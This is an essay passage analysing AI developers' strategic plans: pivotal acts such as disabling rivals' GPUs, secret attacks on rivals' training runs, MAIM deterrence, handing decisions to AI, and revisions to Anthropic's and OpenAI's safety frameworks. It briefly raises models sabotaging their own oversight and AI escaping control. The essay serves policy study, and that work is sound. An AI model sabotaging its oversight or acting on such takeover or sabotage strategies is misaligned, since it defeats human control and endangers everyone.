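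Yudkowsky's usual example is to release self-replicating microscopic machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that trains AI. Yudkowsky uses this example only to show how powerful the act would have to be, and doesn't recommend it. The act Yudkowsky has in mind would be easier to carry out safely, but is also outside the "Overton window", the range of politically acceptable ideas. One reader asked whether it had ever reassured anybody to hear that the real proposal was different but equally extreme. Another said it had. Still, a hint like this alarms outsiders about as much as the real plan would, without giving them anything specific to criticise.

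Yudkowsky later proposed publicly that governments should stop AI development. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article in *Time*, called for an international ban on large training runs, with no exception for militaries, and said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre. Some critics misread this as a call for nuclear strikes, though Yudkowsky did accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. The proposal survived the outcry, and MIRI has since made an international agreement to halt development a main aim of its public work.

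In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the researcher Andrew Critch accepts much of the argument for pivotal acts, including that AGI could kill everyone and that one of the remaining projects probably would if the world let them all continue. But he doesn't think it follows that the first safe developer should shut down the rest by force. He argues that before a company reaches AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

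Critch also argues that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. The company has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards everyone else, and other organisations stop cooperating with it. As the team grows, its members begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. Once they have a powerful tool, they feel pressure to use it before anybody can stop them. Departing staff tell competitors about the intention, and the competitors race harder because they fear for their property and even their physical safety. If Critch is right, keeping the plan secret avoids little of this harm.

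Critch thinks humanity should have some way to disable dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies shouldn't be the ones planning it. A commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. Critch's later essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposed spreading the work across many people and institutions, which would be harder to coordinate but less reckless. Yudkowsky doubted that even this could succeed without politically unacceptable steps.

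The key question is whether evidence can persuade governments to act in time. Company leaders are at least trying Critch's approach. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that they were urging governments, rivals and other institutions to restrain the whole field.

### Who would hold the lead

In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating a new corporate structure, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed Elon Musk that the proposed terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

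In an earlier email, from January 2016, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything in the meantime would help recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Someone who joined OpenAI that year because of its openness would have wanted to know this. The emails about control mattered to far more people, since anyone might have had to live under the result.

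Amodei has been much more open about seeking a lead, though for a group of countries. His October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear, even if temporary, advantage in AI by securing its supply chain, moving quickly, and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually, its adversaries would find it better to accept the offer than to compete.

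The physicist Max Tegmark objected that the coalition would be racing to build something that nobody knew how to control. But the proposal caused no great scandal in the United States, which was already restricting China's access to chips. Evidently, a company leader can state such an ambition in a country that would share the lead. Foreign governments have more to fear, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

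### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, a dispute over ceding human control to AI showed how much trouble a company can have over a position it has never fully set out. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article cited a product slide, revealed in litigation and several years old, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". It also cited Amodei's past remarks, including one in favour of handing "life-critical" decisions to AI, though Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

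Rival executives were already arguing for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman wanted people to keep their agency over the future. According to Mills, some AI leaders complained privately that talk of handing decisions to AI was feeding a political backlash. Wes Moore, Maryland's governor and a possible presidential candidate, said God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity and "not to robots".

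Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. According to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it do a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

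The distinction between governing and doing a task resolves part of the dispute, but it is harder to apply to an idea in Amodei's 2024 essay. The essay describes a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. A plan could settle such cases by listing which decisions the company expects AI to make, who would approve handing them over, and who could reverse that. The list would anger some people, but critics would have less reason to infer the company's intentions from an old slide.

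A company may also expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will come to run companies and governments. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball says people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball himself rejects the view. A developer that expects a handover could publish that forecast separately from its goals, so that people who dislike the prospect have time to prevent the handover.

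### Karnofsky's private document

Pausing alone is the least sinister of the five strategies, but people still hesitate to say when they would do it. Karnofsky's document on when a unilateral pause might be right, for example, is private. His public explanation for Anthropic's 2026 policy helps to show why the subject is awkward. For a long time, a company may be unable either to show that its models are safe or to convince others that they are dangerous. A pause during that period could make people take its next warning less seriously.

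This is a good reason not to promise a pause in advance, but a weak reason to keep the document private, since Karnofsky could publish it as one person's provisional thinking. Pausing has also become easier to discuss now that OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly paused some of their work.

### The publicity test

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person taking it could not announce the principle behind it. He reasoned that if a ruler has to hide a policy because everyone would predictably resist it, that resistance could only come from the policy threatening them all with injustice.

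A policy can pass this test and still be unjust because, as Kant pointed out, someone with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide anything. A developer that already had a decisive strategic advantage could announce exactly what it planned to do, because nobody could stop it. The test is therefore most useful before anyone has such a lead.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied a similar condition to the basic rules of a society. The people choosing those rules must assume that everyone will know them. This allows the police to run a secret operation under a public law, but it rules out a constitution whose real principles only officials know. Most company plans are nothing like a constitution, but a plan that settled who would control superintelligence could affect people's lives as much as one, which is a reason to hold it to Rawls's standard.

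In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that if the right action is whichever produces the most happiness, it may sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly, for instance because others would follow the example with worse results. He applied the same reasoning to this view and concluded that it should itself be kept fairly secret. On this view, a developer that could save everyone by quietly disabling its careless rivals should do so, and should not publicly defend doing so.

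Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. A small elite knows the true reasons for its policies and manages a population that doesn't. Such an elite also loses a chance to discover its mistakes, because the people those mistakes would harm never hear the reasons and can't dispute them.

But governments keep some secrets that hardly anyone resents. Drivers know that the police use unmarked cars but not which ones, and the police could not catch many speeding drivers if they published the number plates. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) that a secret can be legitimate if citizens and their representatives have publicly considered whether to allow secrets of that kind. This requires a public description specific enough for people to object to. A company that announced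 only that it would "do whatever safety requires" would not have told people what they were being asked to accept.

### A secret pause and a secret attack

Suppose a developer secretly intends to stop training if its models begin to sabotage their own oversight. Publishing this plan would give competitors time to prepare, and some investors might sell their shares. But competitors have no right to make the developer keep going, and customers are entitled only to what their contracts promise. Investors have a better complaint, because they are paying for growth that the developer may choose to give up. The developer can address this complaint by warning investors in general terms that it may stop training for safety reasons at any time and at great cost.

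With a warning like that, the secret intention passes the publicity test. Lying about it would still be wrong, and a secret agreement with competitors to pause together would raise antitrust problems. A secret decision *never* to pause, whatever the test results, would be much harder to defend, because the people it endangered would have good reason to resist it.

Suppose the developer secretly intends to use its first AGI to corrupt its rivals' training runs. If it announced this, it would meet the kind of resistance Kant had in mind: the rivals would strengthen their defences, some of its own staff would resign, and the government might seize the project. Careful developers would object as strongly as careless ones, since none could be sure of being spared.

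A follower of Sidgwick could reply that if the rivals are about to kill everyone, the attack benefits even them. That would be a powerful argument if the developer could be sure of its premise. But every developer has to judge for itself whether the others are that dangerous. Suppose there are five, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to attack. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one makes this mistake is

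1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the "unilateralist's curse". Secrecy makes it worse, because others can't point out a developer's mistake if they don't know what it is planning.

A government could meet Thompson's condition more easily than a company. A legislature could openly authorise an agency to disable AI that had escaped human control, let the agency keep its methods secret, and require it to report to an oversight committee. American law handles covert operations in roughly this way, requiring the president to approve them and inform the intelligence committees of Congress. Such a law would give the agency permission from its own country's citizens, but only an international agreement could give it permission from people in other countries whose data centres it might attack. A company cannot give itself such authority, which supports Critch's view that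 companies should not be the ones planning to disable other people's hardware.

### Threats that have to be public

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive advantage through superintelligence. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project before that happened, with measures ranging from covert interference in training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They could discuss this openly partly because they were describing what states would do, not a company's secret intentions.

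A threat can deter only those who know about it. If a state secretly decided to bomb any data centre where AI had taken over designing its successors, a rival might build one without knowing it risked attack. The state would then have to either attack or abandon its policy, whereas a clear warning might have prevented the project.

A warning can provoke an attack. Kant considered a group of small states that feared a growing neighbour and meant to attack it before it could attack them. If they announced this, the neighbour would strike first. A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project works if the rival would rather stop than suffer the damage. It backfires if the rival thinks it can hide the project, finish it in time, or disable the attacker.

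*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why nuclear deterrence is more stable. Suppose a first strike succeeds with probability *π* and wins a prize worth *V*. If it fails, the attacker suffers destruction *D*, and it pays a cost *I* for acting in either case. Striking is worth no more than waiting when the prize is worth

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

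With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, a state with an even chance of success would strike only for a prize worth more than 102. If its chance fell to 10 per cent because the other side could retaliate, the prize would have to exceed 910. Nuclear states can also wait safely as long as both sides can retaliate. In a race to AGI, the loser may be unable to retaliate after the winner finishes, and would also suffer if the winner lost control of its system. Each side therefore has a reason to act before the other finishes.

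For this reason, MAIM relies on preventing a rival's success rather than punishing it afterwards. A state therefore has to know how far the rival has got, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses this weakness. Publishing the threat can make prevention harder because it gives the rival a reason to hide and fortify its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

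Critics object that threats of sabotage could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would be tempted to attack a superintelligence project even if no one had proposed a doctrine for doing so. They want states to discuss which activities would provoke a response, start with mild measures, and let each other verify what they are doing. Political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that a threat might not deter anyone, since a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could still push a rival towards less dangerous methods, and that having to defend against sabotage would slow it down. Threats of sabotage are therefore useful for delaying a rival, but a frightened rival might still strike first.

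*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether AGI could lead states to war. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, states are most tempted to attack when their leaders believe in powerful AI. Even if a developer's plan contained no threat, a detailed explanation of how superintelligence would give one country dominance might help convince another country's leaders to attack.

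Keeping the plan secret would not remove this risk, because company leaders already say much of it in public. Hendrycks and Khoja cite Amodei's statement that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage", and argue that states can't base their security on the hope that he is wrong. A foreign government that has read this but hasn't seen a plan has to guess how the company would use its lead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A developer can contribute by publishing the limits it would accept on its own power and the inspections it would allow, as long as it gives foreign governments some way to check that it is sincere.

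## Fixed commitments, discretion and the cost of revising a public promise

A developer that publishes limits on its own conduct promises to keep to them even though doing so may become very expensive. If it then changes its mind, it looks worse than a company that never promised anything, so a cautious executive could conclude that it is safest not to publish a plan. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, mostly as it affects central banks.

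### Why people break good promises

A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but its maker later no longer wants to follow it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would like nobody to live there, so it announces that it won't build dams to protect houses. But once people have built houses, the government would rather protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. A law against building there would have prevented the problem.

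Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983. If inflation is higher than people expected when they agreed their wages, firms hire more workers for a while, so a central bank is tempted to cause a surprise. In a simple version of their model, the bank's loss each year is

π²/2 − 6(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected, both in per cent. The first term is the harm from inflation, and the second is the benefit from the surprise. The bank keeps raising inflation until one more point would do more harm than good, which happens at 6 per cent. People know this and expect 6 per cent, so there is no surprise. The bank's loss is 18, when it could have been 0 if the bank had been able to bind itself to zero inflation.

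Reputation helps the bank keep its promises, but only up to a point. Suppose people believe the bank's target until the bank misses it, and then expect 6 per cent inflation for a year. If the bank breaks a promise of zero inflation, it gains 18 this year and loses 18 next year, so a bank that cares even slightly less about next year will break it. If the bank gives next year half the weight of this one, the most ambitious promise it will keep is 2 per cent. If it broke that promise, it would gain 8 and lose 16 a year later, which it counts as 8. A promise can therefore be too ambitious for the penalty to enforce, and a more modest promise may do more good because the bank will keep it.

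An AI developer faces the same temptation. Promising to pause at some distant level of capability requires little sacrifice at the time and wins trust. When a model reaches that level, the developer must give up revenue, and perhaps its lead over competitors, to keep the promise.

### Exceptions that everyone can see

A rule with no exceptions can do great harm in circumstances nobody foresaw, so economists also study escape clauses, which are stated conditions for dropping a commitment. Britain promised to exchange its banknotes for gold at a fixed price, suspended the promise in 1797 during a war with France, and restored it at the old price in 1821. Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland argued in "The Gold Standard as a Rule" (1995) that suspensions like this were compatible with the rule, because everyone could see the war and people expected the old price to return afterwards.

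Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992 why exceptions to a commitment should carry a penalty. If politicians face a penalty for overruling a central bank, they will do so only in a severe crisis. Matthew Canzoneri had pointed out in 1985 that when a bank's reason for an exception is its own private forecast, the public can't tell a justified exception from a broken promise.

AI developers are usually in the situation Canzoneri describes. Anyone can look up the inflation rate, but a developer runs and interprets most of the tests that decide whether its own rules apply. The results can also be unclear. Anthropic reports that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. It says this prevents it from arguing strongly that the risk is low, but doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

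A developer also differs from a central bank in who controls the rule. Legislatures usually set a central bank's mandate, whereas Anthropic's executives propose changes to its policy and its board approves them. A developer that pauses may lose customers to a company with weaker safeguards, a risk that a central bank doesn't face when it keeps inflation low. A central bank has a reason to protect its reputation because it makes much the same decision every few weeks, while a developer may face its most important decision only once.

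The developer's promise is sturdier in one respect, because it depends less on people believing it. Much of the benefit of a promise of low inflation comes from people believing it, but a filter that stops people from getting help with a weapon works even if nobody expected the company to build it.

### A rule that may turn out to be wrong

Suppose a developer publishes a rule that it will stop training if a model passes a certain test. The rule has a 70 per cent chance of proving right, in which case following it is worth 10 to the world. It has a 30 per cent chance of proving wrong, perhaps because the test measures the wrong thing, in which case following it is worth −15. Dropping the rule is worth 0 in either case. The developer learns whether the rule is right before deciding whether to follow it. It privately gains 1 by dropping a right rule and 8 by dropping a wrong one.

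| Cost to the developer of dropping the rule | What it does | Average value to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always drops the rule | 0 |
| 2 | Keeps a right rule and drops a wrong one | (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 2) = 6.4 |
| So high that it can't drop the rule | Always keeps the rule | (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 15) = 2.5 |

The middle calculation counts the developer's cost as a loss to the world too. Any cost between 1 and 8 would make the developer choose correctly, and the best is just above 1, since a higher cost only adds to the loss from correcting a mistake. With these stakes, a fixed rule is better than none only if the chance that it is right is above 60 per cent.

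The good result in the middle row depends on the developer gaining more from dropping a wrong rule than a right one. Suppose it gains 5 either way, because a pause loses the same revenue whether or not it improves safety. Then no single cost can make it drop wrong rules but keep right ones. With a cost of 2, the developer always drops the rule, and the average value is −2. With a cost of 6, it always keeps the rule, and the average value is 2.5 again.

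The outcome could be worse if a developer gains most from dropping a rule when the rule is right. This may happen because the most capable models may be both the most dangerous and the most profitable. If the developer privately gains 8 from dropping a right rule and 1 from dropping a wrong one, a revision cost of 2 leads it to drop the right rules and keep the wrong ones. The average value is then −(0.7 × 2) − (0.3 × 15) = −5.9.

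Outsiders can avoid this only by judging the reasons for a change. If they punished a developer heavily for dropping a right rule and not at all for dropping a wrong one, the value would be 7, the highest possible, but they would need to know whether the rule was right.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, or pause. Version 3.0 replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026 and changed this basic design. GovAI published a detailed comparison by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, from which most of this table comes:

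| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | No training or release of models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | A list of what Anthropic will do alone, and recommendations for the whole industry that it doesn't promise to follow alone |
| Current protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights | Required at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the industry |
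| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels | No longer a threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed without explanation |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | A separate category |
| Public reporting | Mostly tied to particular models and thresholds | Risk reports every three to six months, which also cover some internal models, and a roadmap of goals |
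| A rival's better safeguard | No commitment | A significant effort to match it if the cost is comparable, though not necessarily a delay |

Anthropic also promised outside review of some risk reports. It lowered none of the protections it already had in place.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic has changed its default safeguards. It used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors have them or if it has a clear lead.

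Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the policy's higher requirements alone. Anthropic could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

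Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old policy was already doing harm. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, which would hurt the company enormously and, in Karnofsky's view, bring little public benefit. Staff therefore felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky didn't think they had made any unreasonable judgments, but wanted to remove the pressure. The worked example leaves out this pressure because it assumes that the developer is honest with itself about the test result.

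Karnofsky also thought the higher targets were unachievable and so motivated nobody. Work on the existing safeguards had been urgent because staff could see how to finish it. The next level seemed to offer a choice between desperate long shots and small improvements made in the hope that the deadline would never come. Karnofsky compared this to running five kilometres, where people go faster when trying to beat their personal record than when trying to beat the world record. Barro and Gordon's model supports a similar conclusion, since a promise gets broken if it is too ambitious for the penalty for breaking it.

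Karnofsky's third complaint was that many people treated any loosening of the first policy as dishonourable, though he had always expected it to need revision. He wanted them to judge each change on its merits, without a strong presumption against it. But some presumption is reasonable when outsiders can't check the developer's reasons and the developer profits from the change. In the worked example, the developer drops every rule if it can revise them without penalty.

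Anthropic revised its policy before it needed the old version's escape clause. Karnofsky feared that using the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could scrap their commitments as soon as those became inconvenient, so he preferred to explain a general revision in advance.

The timing supports both a generous and a suspicious reading. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since February 2025, so it was probably not prompted by any one model. Yet in the new policy Anthropic removed the threshold for models that can do an entry-level researcher's work, only two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached it.

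### A mixed verdict and a charge of broken promises

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred the third option of dropping the promise openly and adding new forms of reporting. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would copy the looser commitment but not the reporting. A report admitting that risk was too high would also attract far less attention than a pause.

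Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was more critical. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* welcomes the company's honesty about the change but argues that it broke promises on which people had relied. The old policy had always said that Anthropic could revise it. The question is what people reasonably believed, and Mowshowitz collects evidence on that:

- When a critic complained that the first policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it.
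- Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees said that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Ulysses had his sailors bind him.
- Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the policy's early text and many staff statements "presented a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than was justified. Thomas called this poor judgement and accepted part of the blame.

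Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied the company had made a U-turn.

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that the stronger impression had helped Anthropic answer critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment but disputed the last point, saying the aim had been to show that such rules worked so that legislators could adopt them.

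Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but also that the company should be held accountable for breaking a promise. Much of the debate treated these as one question, but the two views are consistent. In the worked example, the developer should drop a wrong rule and still incur the cost of 2, because without that cost it would drop the right rules too. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Karnofsky's complaint, arguing that public anger was how the commitments were enforced.

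Mowshowitz promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model by six weeks is a partial test. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. A company can evidently slow down without a rule forcing it to, and investors didn't punish Anthropic as Karnofsky's worries about a pause might have suggested. But six weeks is far shorter than the pauses Karnofsky had in mind, which could have lasted years, and a delay that raised the share price is little evidence that the company would accept a costly one.

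### Clauses about competitors

Most of the developers' escape clauses concern what rivals do. METR's original 2023 proposal let a developer continue past its own limits if other companies were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to stop them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

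Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception. According to GovAI, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, applied whenever another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, as long as it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government to act. Critics who thought that version 2.2 contained an unconditional promise to pause had overlooked this clause, but the company's staff had rarely drawn attention to it.

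OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions on the clause. OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

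The last condition limits a race to the bottom. If two companies both followed it, only the more careful one could lower its safeguards, and only to a level just above the other's, so they couldn't take turns undercutting each other. But both could still end up barely above the least careful company in the industry, which may have no policy.

OpenAI's clause also differs from Anthropic's current policy in that uncertainty about rivals keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place but leaves Anthropic free to continue. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is taking more risk before it can relax its safeguards, while Anthropic's two commitments to delay require clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its competitors are safe. Companies are usually uncertain about their rivals, and Karnofsky himself considers it very hard to know how good competitors' safeguards are or how capable their unreleased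 models are.

Google DeepMind made a looser reservation in February 2025, when it wrote in its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That year, Meta built a comparison with rivals' models into its thresholds. A model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to meet the threshold, so one that added nothing to what people could already do with a rival's model would not meet it. Because Meta would never have to announce an exception, this kind of adjustment is the hardest for outsiders to notice.

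### OpenAI's rules in the summer of 2026

OpenAI found signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards the model would need. OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and security for its research in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August. It also paused some training, as Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and began to rewrite the framework. Constantin estimated that the new monitoring required about 20 per cent more computing power.

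A company invites suspicion when it rewrites its rules just as they begin to apply. But OpenAI's old rules had left something for it to specify, and in September it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold, even though this brought stricter requirements. This is some evidence against Karnofsky's fear that companies will deny reaching thresholds that bring burdensome requirements. However, OpenAI could meet its requirements within weeks, while Anthropic's might have meant stopping for years. The two cases suggest that a company will find it much easier to admit reaching a threshold when it can see a way to meet the requirements.

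OpenAI has since described its next step cautiously. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation. But the company calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and describes its present guidelines as initial.

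### Do developers promise less because of this?

Karnofsky has said that if he had thought it dishonourable to loosen a policy, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one in 2023. He also says that seeing the effects of a rigid policy made him favour fewer commitments. This is direct evidence from someone who helped to invent these policies, but it is one person's account, given while defending a decision to promise less. Competition and a less favourable political climate would also have pushed companies towards fewer commitments, and nobody can measure how much of the change is due to fear of criticism.

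The criticism is also uneven. A reader of Mowshowitz's article complained that people punished Anthropic more for breaking its promises than they punished OpenAI for taking safety less seriously. That may be unfair to OpenAI, but if critics react only to broken promises, they reward the vaguest companies, because a company that promises nothing can't break its word. Critics could correct this by criticising a missing commitment as severely as a withdrawn one.

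Withdrawing a promise can be useful if the developer would not have kept it. If Anthropic was never going to pause for years, removing the promise gave legislators a more accurate idea of what they could leave to companies. But something is lost when a developer drops a promise that it would have kept. Williams and Freund name some commitments that Anthropic could easily have made, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain capability.

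Fear of having to revise a plan is a poor reason to keep the whole plan secret. A company can drop a private plan without consequence, as in the first row of the worked example, where the rule is worth nothing. Secrecy would spare the company embarrassment, but it would also remove the pressure that made the plan useful.

### Goals that a company may miss

Anthropic's roadmap is an attempt to keep some of that pressure without a binding promise. Karnofsky expects staff to work towards a public goal because missing it would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. The company also says in advance how confident it is of meeting its goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records "moderate confidence" in the jailbreak-finding goal, which the company met early. Its automated system beat the best outside submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and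 matched it in the other.

Other goals went less smoothly, according to the updates that Anthropic (2026) publishes with the roadmap. In May, the company postponed a deadline for research on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. In October, it reported that it had broadly achieved the goal but had done little on physical security.

Anthropic retired its main alignment goal 18 days after the target date. That goal included checking samples of training data against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic had stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It had also tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than planned.

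Because Anthropic had called these goals non-binding, it could postpone one and explain why without breaking its word. The explanations are useful, but they don't settle whether each change was justified. A check that finds nothing, for example, may be redundant or too weak to find what is there, and readers of the roadmap can't tell which. Calling a goal non-binding avoids misleading people, but it doesn't solve time inconsistency, since a company can still drop the goals that have become inconvenient and keep the ones it would have met anyway.

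The label also works only if everyone at the company uses it. People relied on the 2023 policy because employees spoke as if it couldn't change. Soon after the rewrite, Kaplan and Thomas were again describing Anthropic as "committed" to parts of the new policy. Mowshowitz and Habryka objected, and Habryka suggested "intending" instead.

Developers could make firmer promises about how they will change their rules than about the rules themselves. Nobody can be 60 per cent sure today which test should stop a training run in 2028, but it is hard to imagine when a company should loosen a safety rule without announcing and explaining the change. Anthropic already publishes its revisions, but it can publish them as late as the day they take effect, and in May 2025 it narrowed a security standard in the same month it first had to meet that standard. A promise to give 60 days' notice of any loosening,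 except in emergencies confirmed by an outside reviewer, would let the company correct a wrong rule while giving critics time to object. It would also make it harder to drop a rule just as a finished model was about to break it.

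## Documents written for an audience and documents that guide decisions

The value of a published safety plan depends partly on whether anyone at the company uses it. Staff may ignore a commitment that the company describes as binding, yet work hard towards a goal that the company can drop at any time. Sociologists have long studied why organisations write plans and policies that have little to do with their daily work.

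### Policies that are separate from the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, job titles, official goals and written policies because the outside world expects to see them, rather than to coordinate the work. An organisation with the expected policies finds it easier to get money and support, and to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not the policies work.

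These policies often conflict with what the work requires. An organisation can leave the policies in place and let staff solve practical problems informally, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. It then has a reason to keep its goals vague and avoid measuring results, because measurement would reveal the gap between policy and practice. In their examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.

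Decoupling is easiest when outsiders can't judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car more easily than they can show that a school has failed to educate someone. Success at preventing an AI catastrophe is even harder to judge, because a year without one may be due to either a company's care or its luck.

### The plan for Prince William Sound

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody knows how to handle. Clarke called them "fantasy documents" and argued that organisations use them to convince people that experts have a danger under control. One example was the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters, according to Guillén's (2001) review of the book.

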